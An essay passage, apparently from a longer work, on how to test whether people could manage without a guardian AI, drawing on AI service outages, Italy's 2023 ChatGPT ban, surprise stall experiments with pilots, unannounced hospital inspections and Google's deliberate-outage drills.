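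People who know when a test will end can put off work until then. If a job takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the AI returns on Friday, and nobody needs the job done before Monday, waiting saves 18 hours of work. Even someone who could do the job by hand might wait. The test therefore shows only whether people can do the work that can't wait. In a week-long AI-off exercise, our waterworks crew would have to repair a burst main at once, but they could leave the pipe inspections until the following week. The exercise would go well, but the crew might not know how to do the inspections, which they would have to do if the guardian were gone for good.

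A longer exercise makes it harder to put off work until the AI returns, though even a month is short for work that people do once a year. Hiding the end date also helps. Organisers could roll a ten-sided die each morning and stop the exercise when it showed a one, so that people would never know whether the end was near. But people would still know that the AI was coming back, so an inspector should also list the work left undone and check whether output jumps once it returns.

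Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, looked for such a jump among people who had not agreed to any test. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI companies and related services and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger of digital-currency transactions. Some traders there write programs that automatically profit from price differences between exchanges. The ledger shows when they release a new program and what trades their existing programs make.

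On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. Two days later it was at 66 percent, and the day after that it rose to 123 percent. This looks like people finishing interrupted work late, though the rise could be due to chance. The total for the four days was still about 15 percent below normal, so some of the work was released later still or never. The ledger doesn't show who uses AI, but the same traders' releases of other kinds of program did not clearly fall, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the cause.

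The trading programs already in use kept running normally. An inspector who looked only at trades would have concluded that these traders did not need AI, but many of them seemed to need it to write the next program. Pump controllers left behind by a guardian could mislead an inspector in the same way, and an outage of a few hours can't show how long the controllers would keep running.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

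Accidental outages solve two of the problems with volunteer studies. They affect everyone who uses the service, including people who would never have signed up for an experiment, and nobody can clear the difficult work out of the way beforehand because nobody knows the date. (Some companies cause outages on purpose to get the same benefit without waiting for an accident.)

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, the companies first reported trouble between 6.23 and 7.45 am Pacific time and declared it fixed between 9.15 and 10.05.

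The cause remains partly unclear. SpaceX blamed the Grok failure on an outage at its data centre in Memphis, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which might explain why Claude failed too. Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had then overloaded ChatGPT. None of the companies has confirmed a common cause. If these guesses are right, a firm that kept Claude as its backup for Grok relied on the same supplier for both, and a firm that turned to ChatGPT did so when many other users were doing the same.

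Much less is known about how the outage affected people's work. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* gives the number of complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, and adds that the coding tool Cursor had trouble because it relies on other companies' models. But the number of complaints doesn't measure how much work was lost, since some may come from people who were barely affected. An analyst told ITPro that downtime can cost firms revenue and delay decisions, which is plausible but is not a measurement of what happened that morning.

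The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped during the outage. This was unsurprising, because the outage lasted only a few hours, began before most Californians start work, and only partly affected Google's Gemini. It doesn't show whether people could have managed without AI for a month.

Researchers have plenty of smaller outages to study. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes how Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analyzed American Downdetector reports. Ookla counted a major disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its normal number of reports. The leading AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. These figures also rest on complaints, so they don't show how long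 each service was down or how much work stopped. Because most of the failures affected one company, its customers may have learned to keep an account with another company rather than to manage without AI.

### A suspension with no end date

The outage that most resembles switching off a guardian AI came from a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The government was concerned that users might bypass the safeguards that limited what Fable 5 would do in cybersecurity. Anthropic suspended access for all customers rather than sort them by nationality.

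Customers had no date for the model's return, so they could not safely postpone work as the Korean student did. But nobody becomes dependent on a model in three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still running. For most customers, the suspension therefore tested how fast they could change models. Greenberg Traurig told clients that switching models might keep their operations going, provided they checked the legal position first.

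### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Researchers have measured the effects of an earlier loss of access much better. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Those four weeks were long enough for postponed work to become urgent, and Italy can be compared with neighbouring countries that kept ChatGPT.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) examined the public activity of 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study covered the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks afterwards. During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 percent relative to that of developers in the other two countries. The researchers counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, which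 doesn't measure the quality of the code.

The 6.4 percent fall is an average that includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the developers (an illustrative figure) had been using it and the ban had no effect on the rest, the users' output would have fallen by about 26 percent. A test of a whole population can therefore miss serious dependence if only some of its members rely on the AI.

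Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found different results. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced developers' overall output showed no systematic change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues, by contrast, found that access to ChatGPT helped novices' output most.

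The difference in the two studies' length may explain part of their disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes slow beginners down because beginners take a long time to spot them, so losing ChatGPT could have helped them for a few days. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software takes longer than four days to design, write and test, so a four-day study would miss much of the effect. The four-week result is more relevant for judging a mandate, but the contradiction about beginners is a good reason not to rely heavily on either study.

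Financial analysts seem to have done worse. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The harm was greater among analysts whose earlier reports seemed to be written with AI's help. The researchers looked for signs of AI use before the ban, so they partly avoided averaging dependent analysts together with everyone else.

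None of these studies shows what happens when people have no AI at all. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that Italians could still use the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, reported that some developers' software releases fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. It also found more Google searches about VPNs and more use of Tor, another tool for getting round blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the developers had probably lost time getting round the ban. The later version no longer reports the large drop, but it still finds tentative evidence that people tried to regain access to ChatGPT.

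The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so every Italian professional who lost access had learned their job without it, unlike people born under a guardian AI.

### Substitutes, and work that cannot wait

Outages in 2023 may have revealed more than outages do today, because people had fewer other AI tools to turn to. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts the fall at about 6 percent on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages that year. Investors who traded less for a few hours may only have been waiting for ChatGPT to come back, though. Cheng told Lee that people needn't fear one failed tool shutting down the market now that big institutions also use Claude, Gemini and others. Lee's article appeared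 in August 2026, and ChatGPT and Claude failed on the same morning the following month.

Customer support staff can't wait like that, because a customer is on the line. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents whose firm gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by an average of 15 percent. It sometimes failed unexpectedly. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these outages, agents who had been using it still did better than agents who never had. They had apparently learned some of its answers.

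This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that help always makes people dependent. The agents hadn't volunteered to lose the AI, they had no warning, and they couldn't put the work off. But many support questions come up repeatedly, so an agent can memorise the answers. If the firm had launched a new product during a long outage, the agents would have had to work out new answers themselves. People who had lost a guardian AI would similarly have to work out how to handle the dangers it had been preventing.

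An inspector could learn a good deal from a guardian's accidental outages, especially by deciding in advance what to measure, since nobody has time to set up a study once an outage begins. But a competent superintelligence might run for thirty years without an outage, and the first one could be the emergency that the mandate was meant to prepare people for.

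## Announced and surprise failures in flight simulators and hospitals

An accidental outage catches people unprepared, but an inspector can't schedule one. A planned test can also catch them unprepared if the organisers withhold some details. Experiments with airline pilots show how much worse people can do when a failure surprises them. A study of American hospitals suggests that even an unannounced inspection changes how people work once they see the inspectors.

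### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, worked with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams to test 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. Their experiment, published in 2013, used emergencies that airlines rehearse. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, list them as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. (In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Wind shear is an abrupt change in the wind.)

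*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before. Casner blamed drills in which "people know exactly what's coming and when".

However, the surprise emergency also looked different from the one the pilots had practised, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from surprise and how much from unfamiliarity.

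### The same stall with and without warning

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated surprise better in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. After a briefing, the pilots practised eight recoveries in the simulator, four of them from stalls. In the test, a sudden tailwind cut the plane's airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

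For one run, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come when the plane crossed a landmark. For the surprise run, they led the pilot to believe that this part of the experiment was about illusions that make pilots misjudge which way they are moving. To make this convincing, they had included questions about such illusions in a questionnaire beforehand. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down at a scale and rate their motion sickness. Half the pilots had the surprise run first.

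| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond to stall warnings in time and avoid a second one | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

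Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when the stall was a surprise, and none met more. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because the pilots had practised stalls in the same session. The average reaction time also rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but some of that increase probably came from looking away from the instruments. The distraction may have affected the other results too, so the experiment doesn't measure surprise alone.

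All 20 pilots recovered safely in both runs, but they lost about 1,700 feet on average in the surprise stall and 1,500 in the expected one. An inspector who recorded only whether the plane recovered would have passed every pilot both times and concluded that surprise made no difference. The missed steps might have mattered more at a lower altitude.

It is also hard to surprise pilots in a simulator, where they are used to things going wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used extra surprising scenarios to offset this expected difficulty. Simulator experiments may therefore underestimate how badly surprise affects pilots on ordinary flights.

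### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

A pilot who knows a stall is coming can decide what to do before it happens. Without warning, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong and work out that it is a stall before starting the recovery. A scheduled check on a known problem tests only the recovery.

Suppose our waterworks crew, working without the guardian AI, notices 80 percent of faults in time, correctly diagnoses 60 percent of those, and repairs 90 percent of the ones it diagnoses. If an inspector announces that a main will burst at ten o'clock on Tuesday, the crew doesn't have to notice or diagnose anything.

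| What the inspector announces (invented) | What the crew must do | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The date and the fault | Repair | 90% |
| The fault but not the date | Notice, repair | 72% |
| The date but not the fault | Diagnose, repair | 54% |
| Neither | Notice, diagnose, repair | 43% |

The crew's skill is the same in every row. If a self-sufficiency mandate required 65 percent, the waterworks would pass every test in which the inspector announced the fault and fail the others.

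Airline accidents also suggest that diagnosis is a weak point. NASA (2015) identified 212 flight crew errors in 12 accidents. The most common was misunderstanding the situation, with 50 cases, while only 10 errors involved carrying out a physical action badly. These counts don't show how often crews got each kind of task right, and they come only from flights that ended in accidents. But NASA's explanation is plausible. Highly practised actions become automatic and hold up under stress, while working out what is happening takes attention and memory, which anxiety disrupts.

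Researchers at NASA's Ames centre tested which flying skills pilots keep after long use of automation. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even though most rarely practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display switched off.

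The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 flew the whole arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. The researchers then made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures. When the altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

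The study had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't prove that they had lost these skills. But all of them reported thorough early training in navigation, and none had kept it up. If automation weakens diagnosis more than execution, announced tests are a poor way to check a mandate, because they leave out the skills people are most likely to have lost.

### Problems nobody has rehearsed

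Even a surprise test can be too easy if it uses a familiar problem. Airlines often have pilots practise engine failures, but Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* attributes only two of 175 reported cases in which business jets abandoned a take-off at high speed to engine trouble. Other possible causes include tyre failures and collisions with animals, and nobody can rehearse them all.

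*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, predicts that unexpected events will become rarer and more peculiar as automation improves. A guardian AI would probably take this much further. If it dealt with every ordinary fault for thirty years, people might have no recent examples on which to base realistic tests.

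The European Union now requires airlines to address surprise in several parts of pilot training, including teamwork and recovery from loss of control (Masson, *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, 2026). Masson warns that rehearsing scenarios can't by itself make pilots immune to surprise, because real events are unpredictable. Another approach is to teach a general way of responding. For *Startle Effect Management* (2018), the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM taught 40 volunteer pilots to calm themselves, gather information and then look ahead. The pilots became better at gathering information after an unexpected event, though the researchers thought the pilots would need more practice for the training to keep working.

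Official pilot checks still use standardised scenarios. These are easier to predict, but they let an examiner compare pilots and apply the same pass mark to all of them. An inspector who gave every waterworks a different, unfamiliar fault would learn more about how well crews diagnose problems, but would find it harder to tell which crew was better or whether a crew had improved since last year.

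### Inspectors who arrive unannounced

Hospital staff don't know when inspectors will come, but they can see them once they arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits each one without notice every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

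*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) uses 2008 to 2012 records from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. It compares patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. When patients fall ill doesn't depend on when inspectors visit, so the two groups should have been similar.

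Of the patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21 percent died within 30 days. Healthcare Dive gives the figure for inspection weeks as 7.03 percent, or about one death fewer for every 550 patients. The fall was largest in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues put the reduction there at 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74. The number of admissions did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals turned patients away.

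In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compared hospital staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer. This is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't show what the staff did differently. An outside expert quoted in The Rheumatologist wondered whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or there was another explanation.

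If Barnett is right, the inspectors never saw the hospitals' ordinary standard of care. Hospitals didn't know the date, so they couldn't prepare specially for that week, but staff could still take more care once the inspectors arrived. The researchers could see the ordinary standard only in records from weeks without inspections.

The effect of being watched matters less if the question is how people would perform in an emergency, when they would presumably try hard anyway. A crew may even perform more like it would in an emergency when it is being inspected than when it is bored on a routine day. But a mandate also has to cover the years after a guardian leaves, and people can't try as hard every week as they do during an inspection.

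### Four things an organiser can hide

An organiser can hide the date of a test, its scenario, the fact that it is a test, or who is watching. Each kind of secrecy prevents a different kind of preparation and has its own drawbacks.

Hiding the date stops people from studying for the test, bringing in their best staff or clearing away difficult work. But the test may then fall on a day when half the crew is ill or a real emergency is under way. Jena, one of the researchers in the hospital study, told Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) that an inspection is "an enormous fire drill" and that the distraction could have harmed patients. Patients were instead less likely to die during inspections. That is reassuring about inspectors who examine a hospital's work, but it is weak evidence about whether switching off equipment the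 hospital depends on is safe.

A hidden date can also become easier to guess. If the Joint Commission chose at random from the 78 weeks between a hospital's 18th and 36th month, the chance of a visit in the coming week would start at 1 in 78. For a hospital still waiting with four weeks left, it would be 1 in 4. To avoid this, the inspectors could keep the chance the same every week. With an average gap of 27 months, however, about one hospital in nine would then go five years without an inspection. (A superintelligence might predict even a well-hidden date.)

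People who aren't told the scenario have to diagnose the fault themselves, and a wrong diagnosis can do damage. A pilot can crash in a simulator without hurting anyone, but a waterworks crew that misreads a real fault might cut off a hospital's water. The organisers therefore need a simulator, or someone who knows the scenario and can stop the test. Unfamiliar problems can also discourage people who fail at them, and Masson advises instructors to watch for negative training experiences.

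Hiding a test from the people taking it requires deception. One pilot in Landman's experiment said that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode", and an inspector would want to study people outside that mode. The pilots had consented to take part, an ethics committee had approved the study, and nobody outside the simulator could come to harm. But a crew that believed its town's water was poisoned might order an evacuation, and somebody could die on the road. After the organisers admitted the deception, people might also doubt the next real warning.

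People also become harder to deceive when a test is repeated. Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who had taken part in similar experiments, and if an inspector tested the same waterworks every year, the staff would soon learn to expect it.

If inspectors switched off a guardian AI for a surprise test, people might recognise the test at once, because they would notice that the guardian had gone silent. Suppose the guardian really failed once in thirty years and inspectors switched it off twice a year. Of the 61 silences in that time, 60 would be tests, so a sensible crew would assume that any silence was a test. An organiser could hide the purpose of a small fault more easily than the absence of the guardian.

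Secret observation deals with the problem in the hospital study, but it invades people's privacy and can destroy their trust in their employer. Barnett and colleagues avoided this by using records that already existed. A waterworks could likewise judge its crew from ordinary repair logs, if the crew had agreed to that use. But logs from ordinary weeks would record work done with the guardian's help. Somebody would have to switch the guardian off to get logs of unaided work, and the crew would then probably guess that someone was going to read the logs.

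### The case for announcing a test

Given these drawbacks, many organisers prefer to announce their tests, with good reason. People who know what is coming can prepare backups and agree on when to stop, and the test still reveals plenty of faults. In Landman's experiment, half the pilots mishandled the stall warnings and 11 of the 20 failed to use the trim, even though they knew that a stall was coming.

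A failure in an announced test is more informative than a pass. If a crew can't repair a burst main when it knows the time and place, it is unlikely to do better at night without warning. A crew that passes may still be unable to find a leak when it hasn't been told the location. It therefore makes sense to start with announced tests and correct the faults they reveal, then hide the date, and only later the scenario. Organisers can also tell people roughly when to expect a test but not what will fail, as in some exercises that cut the power to military bases.

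But organisers who run only announced tests could badly overestimate what people can do. Staff at the imaginary waterworks repaired 90 percent of faults when they knew what would break and when, and only 43 percent when the inspector hid both.

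## Google's deliberate outages and the practice of failure injection

Large internet companies regularly break parts of their own live systems to find out what else stops working. They often tell staff roughly when to expect trouble but not what will fail. Google has shut down a service because it had been failing too rarely. These exercises are probably the closest ordinary businesses come to switching off a guardian AI to see how people cope.

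### How to break something on purpose

Engineers treat failure injection as an experiment. The software industry calls the systematic version "chaos engineering", and *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short online manifesto last updated in 2019, sets out the method. Engineers choose a measurable output that shows the system is working normally, such as the share of requests it completes. They predict that this output will stay normal both in a group they leave alone and in a group they disturb. Then they break something real in the second group, perhaps by crashing a server or cutting a network connection, and look for a difference between the groups. If they find one, their prediction was wrong, so they repair the weakness and run the experiment again.

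The manifesto recommends experimenting on live systems with real customers, because a system behaves differently under different traffic. It allows for brief harm to customers, but makes the engineers responsible for keeping that harm small.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether our waterworks needs the guardian AI's dashboards. Normally, 99 of every 100 homes have good water pressure. The inspector picks two similar districts, predicts that both will stay at 99, and turns off the dashboards in one of them for four hours, ready to restore them if a hospital loses pressure. If pressure falls in that district, the crew might discover that one valve can be operated only through the guardian's software. They would then replace the valve's controls, and the inspector would repeat the test.

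Measuring the output can reveal dependencies that nobody thought to look for, but it can also hide a failure. If the district has a reservoir of 1.2 million litres and uses 100,000 litres an hour, the taps will run for 12 hours after the pumps stop. The four-hour test would show normal pressure even if nobody on the crew knew how to restart a pump. An inspector would have to run the test longer than the stored water lasts, or check the pumps as well as the taps.

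### From Amazon to Netflix

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, brought game days to Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of a talk by Robbins, describes them as exercises that injected faults into critical systems on a large scale. Robbins would tell the whole company that a data centre (a building full of servers) was going to fail, but not which one or exactly when. Teams had a few months to prepare before somebody actually cut the power.

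In July 2011, the streaming company Netflix publicly described Chaos Monkey, a program that automates the idea by shutting down servers at random. Engineers who know that any server may be shut down have a strong reason to build services that don't depend on a particular one. Netflix later added Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of a whole region of the Amazon computing service that Netflix runs on.

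These drills seem to have helped in a real emergency. In September 2015 a fault in an Amazon database service spread to several other Amazon services, and one backlog took about eight and a half hours to clear. According to *Chaos Engineering*, an online engineering guide, Netflix avoided significant harm because its drills had already forced it to fix how it moved traffic between regions.

Netflix's survival is better evidence than a good score in a drill, since nobody had planned the fault. But Netflix had rehearsed almost exactly this failure, and it survived by switching to a copy in another region, whereas people who lost a guardian AI would have no second one to switch to.

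### A pretend earthquake in California

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded their Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006. It started with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012, it had become an annual exercise that occupied hundreds of staff for several days (Krishnan, *Weathering the Unexpected*, 2012).

At first the organisers required only that the tests be safe and cause no disruption, and Krishnan admits that some weren't very useful. For their first major outage, they took down the servers that manage Google's source code. This exposed several critical functions that relied on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. Once teams had fixed these, the organisers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Google has its headquarters, by actually shutting down a data centre that housed some of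 the company's internal systems.

Some services turned out to exist only in that data centre. Other failures were harder to foresee. Offices in other parts of the world had to take over emergency duty from headquarters, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system affected by the outage. The software for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, so a check of the software alone would have recorded a success. But it was useless there, because the approvers were all cut off at headquarters and nobody else could change the list of approvers.

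Google's engineers had built these systems themselves but didn't know everything the systems depended on until they deliberately caused outages. After thirty years under a guardian AI that had designed much of the infrastructure, people would presumably know even less. An inspector could ask every waterworks and hospital to list what it needed the guardian for, but the lists would almost certainly be incomplete.

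The drills also exposed problems with written plans. Google's plan for emergency communications was for people to join a particular conference call. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, and everyone else had to listen to the hold music.

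The rise from one person to more than 100 is an improvement, but it mostly shows that staff had learned from the first drill. It is weak evidence of whether they could find another plan that nobody had yet tested. Similarly, if a guardian's inspectors ran the same exercise every year, scores could rise because people were getting better at that exercise while their other skills faded.

### Workarounds that bring the support back

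When the Bay Area data centre went down, some teams tried to keep their services running on the workstations at their desks. Those desks were at headquarters, close to the simulated earthquake, so the organisers disconnected the campus as well, although the workaround would have passed a test of running without the data centre alone. The outage had also disrupted the identity-checking systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. With nobody able to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

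The organisers' decision suggests that a workaround should count only if it would still be available in the real event. The workstations would not count, because a real earthquake would have cut them off too.

In another of Google's tests, the organisers simulated a long power cut at a data centre, which had to buy large amounts of diesel for its generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Nobody there knew where to find the procedure for emergency spending, but they found an employee who offered to put the whole six-digit bill on a personal credit card. This was probably a legitimate solution, because a power cut at one site wouldn't stop the card from working, but other data centres might not have an employee with a high enough credit limit.

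People would look for ways around the removal of a guardian AI, as some Italian developers did when ChatGPT was banned in 2023. They might phone friends in a district where the guardian was still running, or use a simpler AI that passed its hardest questions to the guardian. Neither would help if the guardian were gone everywhere. An inspector therefore has to watch how people solve problems as well as count how many they solve. Otherwise, a crew that repaired 70 percent of faults by phoning the next town would score the same as one that repaired 70 percent by tracing the pipes.

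Blocking every workaround would be a mistake, though. If the guardian really disappeared, people would improvise, and improvising is part of what they can do unaided. A test that allowed only official procedures would have stopped the data centre from buying fuel it could in fact have bought.

### Taking people away

Google's organisers also bar critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part, to find out whether everyone else can manage without them. An inspector could do the same at a waterworks, because a crew that depends on its one experienced engineer isn't much safer than a crew that depends on an AI.

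In the slides *Chaos Engineering For People Systems*, Dave Rensin, an infrastructure leader at Google, proposed a "Wheel of Staycation" that makes one randomly chosen team member unavailable each week. That person stays at work and can chat over lunch but must not discuss work or answer questions about it. The rest of the team should notice the absence and find ways to cope. An outsider can end the experiment early, which would show that the team can't do without the chosen member.

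Barring the experts makes the test harder immediately, but the organisers must know who the experts are. If they choose whom to bar at random, they will eventually pick someone nobody realised was indispensable. Suppose only one member of a ten-person crew knows how to restart the pumps. With one random draw a week, the chance of picking that person is 10 percent in any given week and more than 99 percent (1 − 0.9⁵²) over a year.

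Rensin also suggested ways to make people less helpful without removing them. In one five-day exercise, a fifth of the team must wait at least an hour before answering any work email. Rensin expected teams to find this unbearable within about two days. In another, one or two people spend a day giving some wrong but plausible answers, and colleagues have to work out which ones are wrong. Their emails carry a warning, and they correct the errors the next working day.

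One reason for a self-sufficiency mandate is that people might need to recognise that a guardian AI had gone wrong. A version of the last exercise that gave them false advice could test this, whereas switching the guardian off can't. It would be safer to have people rather than the guardian write the false advice, and to use it only where a mistake could do no harm. The waterworks could do this in a simulator, with a made-up recommendation to open the wrong valve.

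### Failing without taking the test

Some teams at Google already know that their service would collapse in a given test, and why. Krishnan explains that such a team may declare its service failed in advance, and the organisers then leave the service running. A service can pass only by going through the test.

This rule avoids pointless damage and keeps the hardest cases in the results, unlike METR's study, whose results didn't include the tasks that developers held back.

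The pass rate may be too low, because some teams may declare failure just to avoid the nuisance. For a mandate, an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. The treatment of teams that admit they would fail also matters, because few waterworks would volunteer that information if a government fined every one that failed. Krishnan thinks organisations should concentrate on fixing faults and not reprimand people for them.

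An exemption can also hide other failures. Suppose a town's water testing laboratory declares that it can't work without the guardian, and the inspector leaves the guardian running there. The hospital and the food factory keep receiving the laboratory's results during the exercise. Both may pass even if neither could cope with the laboratory closed. To test that, the inspector would have to cut them off from the laboratory as well.

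Google's organisers are unusual in hoping for bad results. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes on the tests, lists failure as the measure of success and suggests rethinking the design of any test in which everything goes well. A company can hope for failures because it mainly wants to find its own faults. An inspector checking a mandate has to pass or fail the guardian's operators, who would want to pass. It would probably help to have one group run exercises to find faults and another decide whether the mandate has been met.

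### Tests that get out of hand

Even an apparently small test can do a lot of damage. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how engineers tried to find hidden dependencies by blocking access to one database out of a hundred. Reviewers had examined the test thoroughly and thought its effects would be limited. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test at once and tried to restore access, but failed because they had never tested the procedure for undoing the change. They restored access another way within an hour.

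Google now requires engineers to test the procedure for undoing a change before any large exercise of this kind. The same precaution would make sense before switching off a guardian AI, because a town that couldn't switch it back on would face a real disaster.

The company has other safeguards. According to the workshop notes, real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, and the tests must not affect outside users. A command centre, staffed mostly by technical experts, watches every test and can reverse it. This makes the exercise safer, but it is also a form of standby rescue. Even so, Krishnan acknowledges that the programme has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue.

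In *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, Treynor (2020) explains that Google brings down parts of its live services, but uses computing capacity that it doesn't need at the time. If engineers can't find a solution quickly, the organisers stop the test before customers need the capacity again. Treynor, who has led Google's reliability engineers since the beginning, also says that earlier simulations of natural disasters helped when the pandemic kept staff out of the office.

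This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it removes much of what makes a real outage hard. Our waterworks could do the same by testing its crew on a spare pump at night. The test would show whether the crew could repair a pump, but not whether they could do it while half the town had no water.

### The service that failed too rarely

Chubby is a system that Google's programs use to coordinate with one another. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes it as providing locks and a small amount of reliable storage. A lock gives one program the exclusive right to do something, so that two programs don't both try to take charge of the same job. Within a few years of Chubby's creation, some installations were each serving tens of thousands of programs at once.

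*Service Level Objectives*, the fourth chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes the planned outages of Chubby, the company's lock service. Google spread one version of Chubby across several regions, and this global version failed so rarely that engineers began to build services as if it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that the public noticed.

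Making Chubby more reliable would have made failures rarer but encouraged engineers to depend on it more. Google instead decided that the global version should meet its availability target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures haven't pushed availability below the target in a given quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose. A team whose service can't run without Chubby then discovers the problem within months.

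Suppose the target is 99.99 percent availability. Google's *Availability Table* treats a quarter as 90 days, or 129,600 minutes, so the target allows about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. If real failures had already lasted 4 minutes in a quarter, the engineers could add a deliberate outage of about 9 minutes. If real failures had lasted 20 minutes, the engineers wouldn't need to add anything.

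A published target alone doesn't prevent overreliance, because people plan around the service they actually get. Google also takes some of its other services down periodically, reasoning that customers who have gone six months without an interruption will build their businesses on the assumption that there will never be one. A guardian AI that worked perfectly for thirty years would give people a much stronger reason to stop preparing. Regular outages might counter the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since an employer who expected the guardian to go offline every quarter would have a reason to keep training staff.

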